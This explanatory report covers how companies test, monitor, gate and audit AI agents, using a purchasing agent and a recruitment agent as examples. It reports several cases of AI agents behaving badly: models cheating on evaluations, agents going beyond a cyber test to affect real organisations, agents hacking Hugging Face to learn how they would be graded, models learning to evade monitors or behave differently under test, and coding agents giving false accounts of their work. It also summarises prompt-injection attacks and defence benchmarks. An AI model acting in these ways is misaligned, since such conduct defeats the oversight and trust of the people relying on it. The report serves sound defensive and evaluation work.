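A judge can also examine how an agent reached its answer. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an AI that reviewed the written reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5 detected many cases of cheating. Checking only the final answers might have missed some of them.

Even an accurate judge raises many false alarms if bad outputs are rare. Suppose one in 1,000 messages is bad, and a judge flags 90% of the bad messages and 2% of the good ones. Out of 10,000 messages, it flags nine of the ten bad ones and about 200 good ones, so only about 4% of its flags are correct. Automatically blocking every flagged message would mostly block good ones, but a company could instead have a person read the flagged messages, which is much less work than reading all 10,000.

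### Tests, monitors and audits

Before release, developers can run an agent on prepared tasks in a copy of the real system and compare the results with the correct ones. Xu (2026), in *AI Agent Systems*, advises testing the agent as a whole system, because realistic tasks with tools reveal failures that question-and-answer tests miss. Developers should report safety violations, cost, delay and gaps in the records as well as the success rate. The manufacturer could replay 200 old purchase requests, running each several times because the model's output varies, and hide injected instructions in some of the suppliers' emails.

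A test can reveal behaviour that nobody thought to prohibit, but it can also do harm. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the UK AI Security Institute's test of Claude Mythos 5. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with its cyber safeguards off and internet access on. In nine of 43 runs, it went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. Internet access was standard in the institute's cyber tests at the time, but no longer is.

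Once the agent is in use, a live monitor can follow its tool calls and pause a run that looks wrong. If the purchasing agent opens 300 supplier records to order one batch of seals, each lookup is permitted, but the total is suspicious. Other monitors review the logs after the run. They are easier to add because they don't slow the agent down. In 2026, Anthropic extended this kind of monitoring to most of its internal use of frontier agents.

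An auditor examines fewer runs in more depth. If ten of a year's orders are bad and the auditor checks a random 5% of all the orders, the chance of finding at least one bad order is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The auditor can improve these odds by also checking every order with a warning sign, such as a sudden rise in a supplier's prices.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a wider search for cases like the break-ins during the company's cybersecurity tests. A simple scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude then reviewed them. The earlier, narrower search had missed the fourth incident because it overlooked a whole set of transcripts from runs with internet access, so reading the included transcripts more carefully would not have found it.

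### A recruitment agent that breaks no rule

Suppose a company uses an agent to screen applications for a customer-service job. The agent may read applications, score them and invite people to interview, and it never receives an applicant's sex. Over three months it handles 1,000 applications, and every action is within its permissions. It sends 260 invitations:

| | No long career break | Career break of over a year | All applicants |
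|---|---|---|---|
| Men invited | 175 of 500 (35%) | 5 of 100 (5%) | 180 of 600 (30%) |
| Women invited | 70 of 200 (35%) | 10 of 200 (5%) | 80 of 400 (20%) |

Women's selection rate is two-thirds of men's. US federal guidelines on employee selection generally treat a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact. If the agent were equally likely to invite men and women, a gap this large would arise by chance about once in 2,400 batches of this size.

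The agent rarely offers an interview to anyone who has taken a long career break, and half of the women have taken one, compared with a sixth of the men. An auditor who compared a man and a woman with identical work histories would find no difference in treatment. A filter that screened the agent's stated reasons for sexist language would also find nothing, because "prefers recent experience" is an ordinary reason.

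Cao and colleagues want software to rule out unsafe operations in advance instead of detecting them afterwards, which works if somebody can list those operations. In this case, no single invitation or rejection is clearly wrong, so the company doesn't know what to prevent until it has counted the results.

The count doesn't show whether the preference is justified, so the company has to decide whether an unbroken work history matters for the job. If it doesn't, ordinary code can remove employment dates from the applications before the model reads them. If men and women do equally well on everything else, the same 260 invitations would go to about 156 men and 104 women. The 24 or so women who already missed an interview can benefit from the correction only if the company still has vacancies.

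The pattern also takes time to emerge. After the first 50 applications, the agent might have invited nine of 30 men and four of 20 women, again 30% and 20%, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about half the time. At these rates, the gap would become statistically significant at the conventional 5% level only after about 300 applications. If the company instead tests each week's applications separately, even a fair agent will fail about one test in 20, or two or three a year.

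The company could not rely on complaints to find this pattern, since rejected applicants seldom know whom the agent invited. If 20 of the 740 rejected applicants ask for a review and recruiters reverse ten of the decisions, they have reversed 50% of the decisions they reviewed but only 1.4% of all rejections. Neither figure is the agent's error rate, because nobody has checked the other 720 decisions. Recruiters could estimate that rate by rereading a random sample of the applications without seeing the agent's scores.

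Business metrics can also expose the €49,000 order of unneeded seals, which broke no rule. The next stock report might show enough seals to last for years. The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after release, but a company has reason to track business results for any agent that spends its money.

### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose the purchasing agent has placed 500 orders without a serious error. That sounds reassuring, but the true rate could still be as high as about 6 in 1,000. If each run fails with probability *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below *p*, the company needs enough clean runs to bring this chance down to 5%:

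(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For a rate of 1 in 1,000, *n* is 2,995, or about 3,000. Dividing 3 by the rate approximates *n*, so a limit of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean runs. If one serious error occurs, the company needs about 4,700 runs with no other error to support the original claim of 1 in 1,000.

At 60 orders a day, 3,000 runs would take 50 working days. A rate just below 1 in 1,000 would still mean up to 15 serious errors in a year of 15,000 orders. Common failures show up much sooner, which is why the UK institute needed only 43 runs to find a problem with Mythos 5. But 43 clean runs would have ruled out only failure rates above about 7%.

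The calculation assumes that the test runs resemble later work and that somebody notices every failure. If reviewers notice only 80% of failures, the company needs about 3,750 apparently clean runs. It also must restart the count after any change that could affect the agent's behaviour, such as a new model.

A simple count of failures gives a duplicate email the same weight as a deleted database. *Rare Events May Dominate Misalignment Risk* (Scheurer, Hobbhahn and Meinke) instead estimated what agents' mistakes had cost in 25,400 coding sessions at Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models. The costliest 1% of sessions accounted for 20% of the total, and the costliest 10% for 57%. Total harm can therefore grow even as mistakes become rarer, if the remaining ones are severe enough.

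Past sessions also leave the size of the worst mistake very uncertain. Two statistical curves fit Apollo's data best. Over 10,000 times as many sessions, the worst mistake would typically cost about $10,000 under one curve and about $760,000 under the other. A few thousand more clean runs are unlikely to show which curve is right. The purchasing agent's spending cap limits its orders to €200,000 a week in both cases.

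### What the checks miss

Auditing a payment afterward cannot reverse it. Xu counts payments among the high-risk, irreversible operations that should trigger more checks or a person's approval before the agent acts.

A text filter may miss a harmful action if it doesn't check tool calls. For example, if an agent orders ten times too many seals and then writes "Your order is confirmed", the message looks harmless because the wrong quantity is in the tool call. In Baracaldo's survey of common policies, harmful-content detectors apply to single exchanges between a user and a model, not to tools. Xu argues that actions with side effects need stronger constraints than text moderation can provide.

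Sometimes a filter is not running. Anthropic's classifiers meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon did not run on 133 million chats with contractors between May 2025 and April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Accuracy tests would not have revealed that gap, so a company should also check what share of its traffic passes through each filter. Learned filters also do worse against attackers who adapt to them than in tests with a fixed set of attacks.

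People can improve a measure without improving what it is supposed to track. Suppose the manufacturer rewards its developers when buyers cancel fewer of the agent's orders. The developers could make the agent place its orders at 4:59, one minute before the purchasing system sends them to suppliers. Buyers would have no time to cancel, and the cancellation rate would fall almost to zero.

*The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes how hundreds of OpenAI agents gained internet access during an evaluation and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were trying to find out how the evaluation would grade them.

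Training can also make a measure unreliable. If developers penalise a model whenever a monitor flags it, the model may learn to avoid the flag while continuing the behaviour. To avoid encouraging such evasion, Anthropic modified a classifier that it uses during training. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies publish results on alignment benchmarks, but that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to game them. A company that tunes its own agent can reduce this problem by withholding some test cases from the people and software that do the tuning.

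### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Frontier AI developers face a harder version of the manufacturer's problem, because they want to rule out catastrophes that have never happened. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models in high-stakes settings as "low", up from "very low" in February. Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, and that its alignment tests and experience with earlier models made severe, widespread misalignment unlikely. It expected monitoring and blocking measures to limit the harm from narrower problems.

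In October, METR published an outside assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low, but based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

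Good test results are not conclusive, partly because a model may recognise a test and behave differently, which is known as evaluation awareness. Anthropic lists among the report's limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, 3,000 clean test runs can't provide a reliable estimate of its failure rate in live use. A clean monitoring record is also weak evidence unless somebody has measured how much the monitors miss. Anthropic had already found that one set of transcript monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident.

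Experience from live use avoids the problem of artificial tests. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found several of the supporting arguments weak but agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, partly because the public had used the model for weeks without a major incident. Such a record is evidence against frequent, visible disasters, but much weaker evidence against failures that are rare or that a model would attempt only in unusual circumstances.

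Jurkovic and colleagues describe the October review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions during the publication process.

Their reasoning matters to any company that upgrades the model behind an agent. If the old purchasing agent stayed within its limits only because it couldn't find a way round them, its clean record is little help in predicting what a more capable model will do.

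## What comparisons of the two approaches show

To choose between controls, a company needs to see how they handle the same work. Besanson compared five sets of controls in a simulated purchasing department that had company rules but no attackers. Several research teams have tested both filters and gates on the same agents under prompt injection, using benchmarks that include few company rules.

### A simulated purchasing department

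Besanson's program generates 1,000 random orders with a median value of about €4,900 and repeats this 50 times with different random numbers. About 13.5% of the orders go to new suppliers. Orders above €50,000 need approval, new suppliers need a review, and purchasing should slow down once spending over 24 hours reaches €475,000. The simulated agent tries to spend as much as possible, a goal Besanson chose to stress-test the rules.

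In the audit regime, the company checks orders only after it has placed them. The output filter reads text and catches some large orders. "Workflow rules" means a plain if-then test for large orders before the agent calls the order tool. The policy-as-code regime adds a review of new suppliers, and SARC, with its five-field rules, also slows purchasing after heavy spending. The averages per 1,000 orders were:

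| Regime | Large orders placed without approval | Spending overages | New suppliers not reviewed | Cases sent to a person | Added delay per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later audit | 26.8 | 949.8 | 132.3 | 0 | 0 ms |
| Output filter | 19.4 | 947.4 | 132.7 | 0 | 7 ms |
| Workflow rules | 0 | 935.6 | 129.0 | 0 | 12 ms |
| Policy as code | 0 | 937.1 | 0 | 133.8 | 15 ms |
| SARC | 0 | 98.8 | 0 | 160.2 | 21 ms |

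Most of these numbers follow from the assumptions. With the chosen spread of order values, about 27 orders in 1,000 exceed €50,000, and all of them are placed under the audit regime. Besanson assumed that the output filter catches 25% of large orders, which would leave about 20, so the 19.4 reflects that assumption rather than the measured performance of a real filter. The delays are also assumptions, chosen only to give a plausible ranking of the regimes. The count also includes bad orders that an audit finds while the supplier will still cancel them.

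Plain workflow rules did as well as SARC on large orders. An ordinary if-then test is enough to enforce one precise rule, provided every order passes through it. The result therefore supports checking actions before they are taken, but not SARC in particular. Besanson acknowledges that other designs can also block violations of a known hard rule.

The gates differ elsewhere because they contain different rules. Workflow rules missed the new suppliers because nobody had included a test for them. SARC had 89.5% fewer spending overages than policy as code because only SARC slowed purchasing. Besanson expects a policy-as-code system with the same slowdown to show a similar reduction.

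The spending limit also makes overages unusually common. The average order is worth about €10,000, so the agent reaches the €475,000 limit after about 47 orders and then stays above it almost continuously. A company whose limit matched its normal spending would have far fewer overages to prevent. The results don't include how much legitimate purchasing the slowdown delayed.

SARC sent about 26 more cases to people than policy as code did, which is roughly the number of large orders. This is probably because SARC sends those orders to a manager, while policy as code blocks them. Human review takes much more time than the checks. With one 21-millisecond check per order, the checks take 21 seconds per 1,000 orders, compared with 16 hours for the reviews.

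### When the gate makes mistakes

The zeros are for a perfect gate, so Besanson added two kinds of error. The test can fail to recognise a forbidden order (a missed detection), or the order can get through anyway, for instance because the gate is down or bypassed (an enforcement failure). With 10% missed detections and 5% enforcement failures, the agent placed an average of 3.66 forbidden orders per 1,000, compared with 26.8 under later audit.

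Besanson concludes that the remaining violations grow with these errors "rather than with environmental violation opportunity", meaning the number of chances to break the rule. The figures don't support that wording. The gate stops a forbidden order only if detection and enforcement both work, so the expected number that get through is:

26.8 × (1 − 0.90 × 0.95) = 26.8 × 0.145 ≈ 3.9

This is within the margin of error of the simulated 3.66. If the agent proposed twice as many forbidden orders, about twice as many would get through. The manufacturer can therefore reduce violations by making the gate more reliable or by getting the agent to propose fewer forbidden orders, for example by stating the threshold in the agent's prompt.

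The simulation also treats errors as independent, whereas software often fails in the same way every time. For example, a test that ignored the currency field would let through every order for £45,000, even though that exceeds a €50,000 limit. An attacker who found the cases that always get through could succeed every time, even if the average error rate were only 10%.

### Why a large penalty is not a hard rule

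None of the five regimes tries to deter the agent with a penalty in its objective. As explained earlier, Besanson rejects that approach because a risky action can still be worth taking if a violation is unlikely enough. With a gain of €1,000, a penalty of €1 million and a 0.0005 chance of a violation, or 1 in 2,000, the expected value is:

0.9995 × €1,000 − 0.0005 × €1,000,000 = €999.50 − €500 = €499.50

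The agent would prefer this to a safe action worth nothing, and over 10,000 such decisions it would break the rule about five times.

The argument assumes that the agent maximises expected value, knows the odds of a violation and faces a finite penalty that the designer set without knowing how small those odds could be. A designer who knows the smallest possible chance of a violation and the largest possible gain can set a penalty large enough to deter the agent. Besanson objects that, in practice, very large penalties make the reward signal numerically unstable.

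The violation must also be uncertain. An unapproved €62,000 order certainly breaks the company's rule, so any penalty larger than the gain would deter this ideal agent. The argument fits better when there is a small chance that a supplier is under sanctions. Even then, a rule that allowed no chance of a violation might exclude every supplier. A company would instead write a condition that code can check, such as "no match on today's sanctions list", and accept the risk that the list is incomplete.

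A language model may not calculate expected values. A warning about a €1 million penalty could fail to change its behavior, like any other instruction in its prompt, but the gate blocks the order whether or not the warning works.

### Filters and gates under attack

Benchmark studies run working agents and measure how often injected instructions succeed. They also need to measure task completion, because an agent could resist every injected instruction by doing nothing.

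Ma and colleagues tested ten defences on 57 AgentDojo tasks in banking, workplace chat and travel. They used a fixed attack and the adaptive, rewritten attacks described earlier. With an agent built on GPT-4o-mini, eight of the settings gave these results:

| Control | How it works | Tasks completed | Fixed attacks that succeeded | Rewritten attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No added defence | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% |
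| Spotlighting | The prompt marks outside text and tells the model not to obey it | 59.6% | 51.7% | 46.8% |
| PIGuard | A classifier removes suspicious sentences | 43.9% | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI | A classifier removes suspicious sentences | 47.4% | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | A language model deletes injected instructions | 64.9% | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| Progent | Code checks tool calls against permissions written by a language model | 63.2% | 8.2% | 7.7% |
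| ROPE | Code blocks sensitive values that came from outside text | 59.6% | 6.4% | 4.4% |
| CaMeL | Code tracks where values came from and checks them before each call | 26.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

PIGuard, ProtectAI and DataFilter screen the agent's input, so they are not strictly outcome-based controls. But like output filters, they assess the content of text, and rewording an attack can defeat both. In one case, PIGuard removed an obvious command from a bill, but when the attack looked like an ordinary billing notice, PIGuard let it through and the agent paid the attacker.

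The three filters did much worse against rewritten attacks, while Progent, ROPE and CaMeL did not. The rewritten attack sometimes scored below the fixed one because Ma and colleagues required it to differ from every attack it started from, whereas a real attacker could use whichever worked better.

CaMeL stopped every attack but completed only 15 of the 57 tasks, compared with 38 for the undefended agent. Progent completed 36, so a gate doesn't have to make an agent much less useful. Small differences mean little here, because each task accounts for almost two percentage points of the completion rate and each test ran only once.

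The choice of model also changes the trade-off between security and task completion. With Claude Haiku 4.5, only 1.8% of rewritten attacks succeeded even without a defence. PIGuard reduced this to 0.8% but cut task completion from 70.2% to 47.4%. Progent reduced attack success to 0.5% and task completion to 63.2%. A more capable model can still be vulnerable with a filter. On DeepSeek-v4-Pro, PIGuard cut completion from 89.5% to 54.4%, and 8.2% of rewritten attacks still succeeded.

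### Open-ended tasks

AgentDojo's tasks are mostly predictable. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, built a harder benchmark of 60 tasks in shopping, software projects and daily life. Each takes about seven steps on average and requires the agent to change its plan. The agent must also follow at least one helpful instruction from outside text, such as a request to log in before paying. With GPT-4o and a fixed attack, the results included:

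| Control | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| PromptGuard 2, a classifier | 60.0% | 27.2% |
| PIGuard, a classifier | 10.0% | 1.7% |
| Tool filter, a list of allowed tools | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT, a plan with a model that reviews changes | 30.0% | 0.8% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% |

PIGuard often removed helpful instructions along with malicious ones. PromptGuard 2 seemed to preserve the agent's usefulness, but it discards a whole document when it detects an injection, so task completion fell to 20.8% under attack. CaMeL could not adapt its fixed program, and Progent often set the wrong permissions when the agent had many tools.

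A gate can do better on these tasks. Ma and colleagues tested ROPE on AgentDyn. With GPT-4o-mini, the agent completed 43.3% of tasks with ROPE and 46.7% without it, and ROPE let through 2.9% of rewritten attacks. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, ROPE lowered completion from 36.7% to 25.0%. Some of the same researchers developed ROPE, so an independent test would be useful.

The manufacturer's purchasing agent does much the same job every day, so a fixed list of tools and steps should limit it less than these results suggest. A general office assistant's work would be closer to the tasks in AgentDyn.

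### Simple lists, better filters and cost

For predictable work, a simple allowlist stops many attacks. In AgentDojo's tool filter, a language model chooses the necessary tools based on the user's request, and code withholds the rest. In Palumbo and colleagues' AgentDojo test of FORGE, described earlier, the tool filter let through 3.1% of attacks and completed 73.4% of tasks, compared with 0.9% and 62.5% for FORGE. A company could reasonably choose the tool filter for low-stakes work and FORGE for payments.

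*Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) reanalysed published AgentDojo runs on 76 tasks. The tool filter let through 6.5% of attacks and an injection classifier let through 7.9%, but the agent completed 69.7% of tasks with the filter and only 42.1% with the classifier. It completed 67.1% without a defence. This analysis and FORGE's test both used fixed attacks.

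Some filters do much better in their developers' tests. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that a filter that cleans tool results matched CaMeL's attack success rate on AgentDojo with GPT-4o and let the agent complete many more tasks. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) also reports a nearly ideal balance between security and task completion on that benchmark, and says DataFilter withstood adaptive attacks designed by people. However, Ma and colleagues later got 33.4% of rewritten attacks past DataFilter with GPT-4o-mini. The difference in models may explain part of the gap, but good results against known attacks are weak evidence of how well a filter will stop new ones.

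Gates and filters can also each stop attacks that the other misses. In the Palumbo test, 0.2% of attacks succeeded by a count that excludes those whose tool calls FORGE blocked completely. Those successes were in the agent's final written answer, which FORGE did not check. An output filter could check that answer, but the test did not include one.

Prompts can help too. Adding the simple defence that repeats the user's request made an agent with FORGE complete more tasks and let through fewer attacks. Without that defence, the agent completed 57.3% of tasks and let through 1.7% of attacks.

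Runtime overhead varies widely. In the AgentDojo test, FORGE increased the average run from 5.9 to 7.7 seconds, and the stricter set of rules increased it to 10.2. On the simulated airline tasks, FORGE raised the average model cost from $0.257 to $0.266 per attempt. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent, according to figures collected in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026). None of these figures includes the work of writing and maintaining the rules.

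### Missing comparisons

Researchers have tested filters against stronger attacks than they have used on gates. Narisetty and colleagues describe a study in which Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences based on prompts, training or detection. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The study did not include system-level defences such as CaMeL.

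Narisetty and colleagues ran a small adaptive test of Progent with Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly weak model. Progent cut the success rate of fixed attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack written to defeat it succeeded 2.6% of the time. Because they tried only one adaptive template, they say the result is consistent with gates being harder to beat but does not prove it. *guardscope* (2026) calls this the only published adaptive test of a policy-based monitor, but Ma and colleagues also ran one on Progent.

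How well a defence works also depends on the kind of attack. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026), attackers corrupted the data an agent relied on instead of adding instructions. Only CaMeL's strict mode stopped every attack, and the other defences let through 22% to 50% of attacks.

*Agent-Sentry* (2026) left CaMeL out of its comparison because of the cost of running it live on every task in a large test set. Li, Wen and colleagues told their agents to finish without asking the user for confirmation, so their results don't measure how well an agent works when it can pause for human approval. Attack success rates also count every success equally, whether the attacker adds a calendar entry or empties a bank account.

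The research most lacks evidence from real deployments. Besanson has not yet connected SARC to a common agent framework, tested it against prompt injection or run it beside a production agent, and lists all three as next steps. Li, Wen and colleagues say even their harder benchmark is far from real-world conditions. Xiang and colleagues warn that existing benchmarks can create a false sense of both usefulness and security.

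The manufacturer could collect some of this evidence itself. Besanson suggests a shadow trial, in which the new gate records what it would have done while the existing controls remain in force. After a month, buyers could count the legitimate orders the gate would have held, and auditors could look for bad orders it would have allowed. The manufacturer would still need to plant its own attacks in a test copy of the system, because a month without bad orders may only mean that nobody tried to fool the agent.

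## Records that let an auditor check each action

The manufacturer can't judge a shadow trial or a real month of purchasing without knowing what the agent did, which rules applied and who approved what. Ordinary software logs often omit some of this. A trace is a fuller record that lists each action, the rules checked, the result of each check and the authority under which the agent acted.

### Logs and traces

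Suppose an auditor asks in June whether a manager approved a €62,000 order in March. The purchasing system has the supplier, the amount and the time. The approval is somewhere in a chat history, and nobody wrote down which threshold applied in March. The auditor can piece together a likely account, a method Besanson calls "audit-by-reconstruction". The method is fragile because a change to the law, the system or the log format can make it wrong without anyone noticing.

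In SARC, the enforcement code writes a log entry as it handles each action, and the rules determine which fields the entry needs. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a log omits information a rule depends on, nobody can tell from it whether the agent followed that rule, however many events the log contains. For example, a log might show that an agent sent an email after a person approved it, but not that the gate had blocked an earlier version. The auditor then can't investigate whether the second version fixed the problem or just got around the rule.

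Writing entries at the gate adds little delay. Aegis, a gate cited by Nian and colleagues, took a median of 8.3 milliseconds to check a tool call and sign a record of it.

The entry for the €62,000 order might contain:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| State before | 12 seals in stock; no open order with this supplier |
| Action | Create purchase order: 200 pump seals, €62,000 |
| State after | Order open in the purchasing system |
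| Rules checked and results | Large order: triggered at the gate. Verified supplier: passed in the order tool. New supplier: not triggered. 24-hour spending: not triggered |
| Response | Held for a manager, who approved after four minutes |
| Chain of authority | Production manager → purchasing agent; the purchasing manager approved this supplier and amount |
| Rule version | Purchasing rules, version 12 |

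Besanson's format also records the tool's reply and how well the action served the agent's objective. It keeps version numbers with the rules instead of in each entry. An auditor will find them useful in both places, because an order that follows one version of a rule may break the next.

### Four checks on every entry

Besanson's audit program reads the rules and the trace, and checks four things:

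- Coverage: the entry has a result for every rule that applied to the action.
- Placement: each check ran at a point that suits the rule's class. A hard rule that exists only in the prompt fails.
- Response: if an action triggered a rule, the system responded as the rule requires.
- Attribution: the entry names the people and agents behind the action, and they have some authority in common.

The program compares each recorded action with each rule. If the time per comparison is bounded, the total time grows in proportion to the number of actions multiplied by the number of rules, written O(|T|·|C|). For example, checking 15,000 orders against 40 rules takes 600,000 comparisons.

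The auditor doesn't need the model or its prompts, because the checks cover what the system did with the model's proposal, not why the model made it. An outsider with the two files can therefore run the audit and get the same answer as the company.

Suppose the company has two rules and no ceiling on the agent's account. Rule A holds orders of €50,000 or more for a manager, and the gate checks it. Rule B blocks orders from unverified suppliers, and the order tool checks it. The trace has three entries:

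| Entry | Order | Rule A, at the gate | Rule B, in the order tool | Response | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gaskets, €3,000 | Not triggered | Passed | None needed | Production manager → purchasing agent |
| 2 | Seals, €62,000 | Triggered | Passed | Held; manager approved | Production manager → purchasing agent; purchasing manager approved |
| 3 | Valves, €55,000 | Triggered | Passed | Warning logged; order sent | Production manager → purchasing agent |

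Every entry passes the coverage check, because it has a result for both rules. All pass the placement check, because the gate checked rule A and the order tool checked rule B. They also pass the attribution check, because the person and agent named in each entry are both allowed to place orders. Entry 3 fails the response check, because rule A requires a hold and the system only logged a warning. Perhaps a developer put the gate in warning mode for a shadow trial and forgot to switch it back.

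The attribution check tests only whether the production manager and the agent share any authority, not whether that authority covers a €55,000 order. The program also accepts the recorded results without rerunning the tests. If entry 3 wrongly recorded that the order had not triggered rule A, it would still pass all four checks. An auditor can catch this error by comparing the recorded amount with the threshold again, which doesn't require the model either.

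Besanson ran the program on the SARC traces from all 50 simulated purchasing runs and found no discrepancies. The simulated system always followed its rules, so the program raised no false alarms, but the runs did not test whether it would catch a fault.

A clean audit proves only that the system followed its written rules in the actions it recorded, not that the rules were lawful or wise. The €49,000 order of unneeded seals would pass, and so would every decision by the recruitment agent that invited fewer women. Besanson calls a system that follows a misreading of the law "auditable but not compliant".

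### Checking a claim about many actions

Companies usually want to make broader claims, such as "a manager approves every large order". Zhao argues in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) that nobody can check such a claim unless it specifies the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records needed and who writes them, and how the auditor will judge the claim.

Zhao's invented example is a firm that says a person approves every external email its agent sends. The auditable version is narrower. It says that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March had prior approval from a person for that recipient and file. Three systems keep relevant records: the agent, a server that issues approvals, and the gateway that delivers the mail. Four emails show what can happen:

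| Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|
| All three records agree on the recipient, file and approval | The email met the policy |
| The agent logged a click on a confirmation in its chat window, but the server's complete log has no approval | The email broke the policy, so the claim about March is false |
| The agent's log names no approval, and the firm has lost the server's log for that hour | Undecidable |
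| The agent's signed log lists three emails, but the gateway delivered four from its account | Undecidable for the fourth, because a person may have used the same account |

The lost log is a fault in the firm's record-keeping, but it isn't evidence that nobody approved the email. A single unapproved email can disprove the claim that every email was approved, but supporting that claim requires evidence that the records include every email. Zhao proves that a log written only by the team under audit cannot provide that evidence, even if the log is signed. If the agent sends an unapproved email and the log omits it, the log looks the same as if the email had never been sent.

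### Missing and altered entries

A common protection against tampering is a hash chain. A hash is a short fingerprint of some data that changes if the data change. In the system described in *aiAuthZ* (2026), the hash of entry *n* is

hₙ = SHA-256(hₙ₋₁, n, contents of entry n)

where SHA-256 is a standard hash function. If someone edits entry 40, its hash changes and no longer matches the one stored in entry 41. A person who controls the whole log can still recompute every later hash, so the company should regularly deposit the latest one with somebody else. *aiAuthZ* also describes how to erase the contents of old entries, including personal data, without breaking the chain.

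A hash chain protects an entry only after the software has written it. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) modified a harness, the program that runs an agent's loop and writes its log. In 14 runs the harness left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had not produced. The hash chain verified all 28 false records. None of the 16 agent frameworks they examined kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

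Records can be incomplete even if no one tampers with them. SWE-agent, a widely used harness for coding agents, rejects some model replies, such as those with several tool calls. It recorded neither the rejected reply nor the rejection, so 19 of its 28 records from runs with GPT-5.5 lacked tool calls that the model had requested, with no sign that anything was missing.

Careful reading is not a reliable way to detect altered records. Dai and colleagues asked three AI models whether records had been altered. Two models each caught 49% of the altered records and wrongly flagged 5% and 20% of the unaltered ones. The third caught 85% but also flagged 42% of the unaltered records. Panels of three people, deciding by majority, caught 37% of the altered records and wrongly flagged 10% of the unaltered ones.

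A second record, kept by software outside the harness, worked much better. It logged the harness's messages to and from the model, the programs the harness ran and the files it changed. Anything that appeared only in this log was an omission from the harness's record, and anything that appeared only in the harness's record was a fabrication or an edit. Comparing the two records under rules fixed in advance caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records.

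In a harder experiment, the harness changed a failed software test to a pass before the model or the record received the result. The second log still exposed all 11 such changes, because it had separately recorded that the test program had failed. The second log generally can't verify the text of a run's final tool result, which never goes back to the model. Someone who controls both logs can also falsify both, unless a third party has a copy. The experiments covered only five harnesses and tasks of up to seven minutes.

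The manufacturer already has a second record in its purchasing system, and an auditor should compare it with the trace. An order that appears only in the purchasing system may have bypassed the gate. An order that appears only in the trace may have failed, or someone may have deleted it from the purchasing system. Neither record would show a purchase that the agent agreed to by email from an unmonitored account.

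The agent should not be able to edit either record. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) reports that the cybersecurity centre of NIST, the US standards agency, has called for logs that resist tampering by agents.

### Finding out which agent acted

When agents pass work to one another, a log may record only the last agent. Nian and colleagues give the example of agent A handing a task to agent B, which uses an outside component to fetch sensitive data. If the log records only B's request, the auditor can't see that A started the task or how B came to use that component.

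Besanson calls a similar problem "attribution dilution". After several handovers, every action may still have an agent's name beside it, but nobody can easily connect it to the person who made the request. SARC therefore attaches each agent's full entries below the entry that delegated the work, forming a tree. For the clerk's €20,000 request described earlier, the tree would be:

- The clerk asks for seals (authority: €2,000).
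  - The assistant agent passes on the request (shared authority: €2,000).
    - The purchasing agent asks for the money (shared authority: €2,000).
      - The finance agent tries to reserve €20,000 (shared authority: €2,000). The system denies the action.

A summary such as "finance rejected the order" would hide the fact that the clerk's limit caused the rejection.

If the company loses the trace, it can recover only part of this information. Nian and colleagues describe a method that hides statistical signals in each agent's text to identify which agent wrote it. The method attributed 82–87% of tokens to the right agent in its main tests, but agent-level attribution was only 22–24% in a test that removed all the agents' identifiers. The method also can't show whether an action followed the rules.

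### When the agent's report is wrong

An agent's own account of its work can't replace a trace. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 reports from real conversations with developers and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37%). In one conversation, an agent said it had ensured that a database's tables would exist before other programs used them. Its code discarded every command to create them, and the agent acknowledged this only after the user reported the same errors again.

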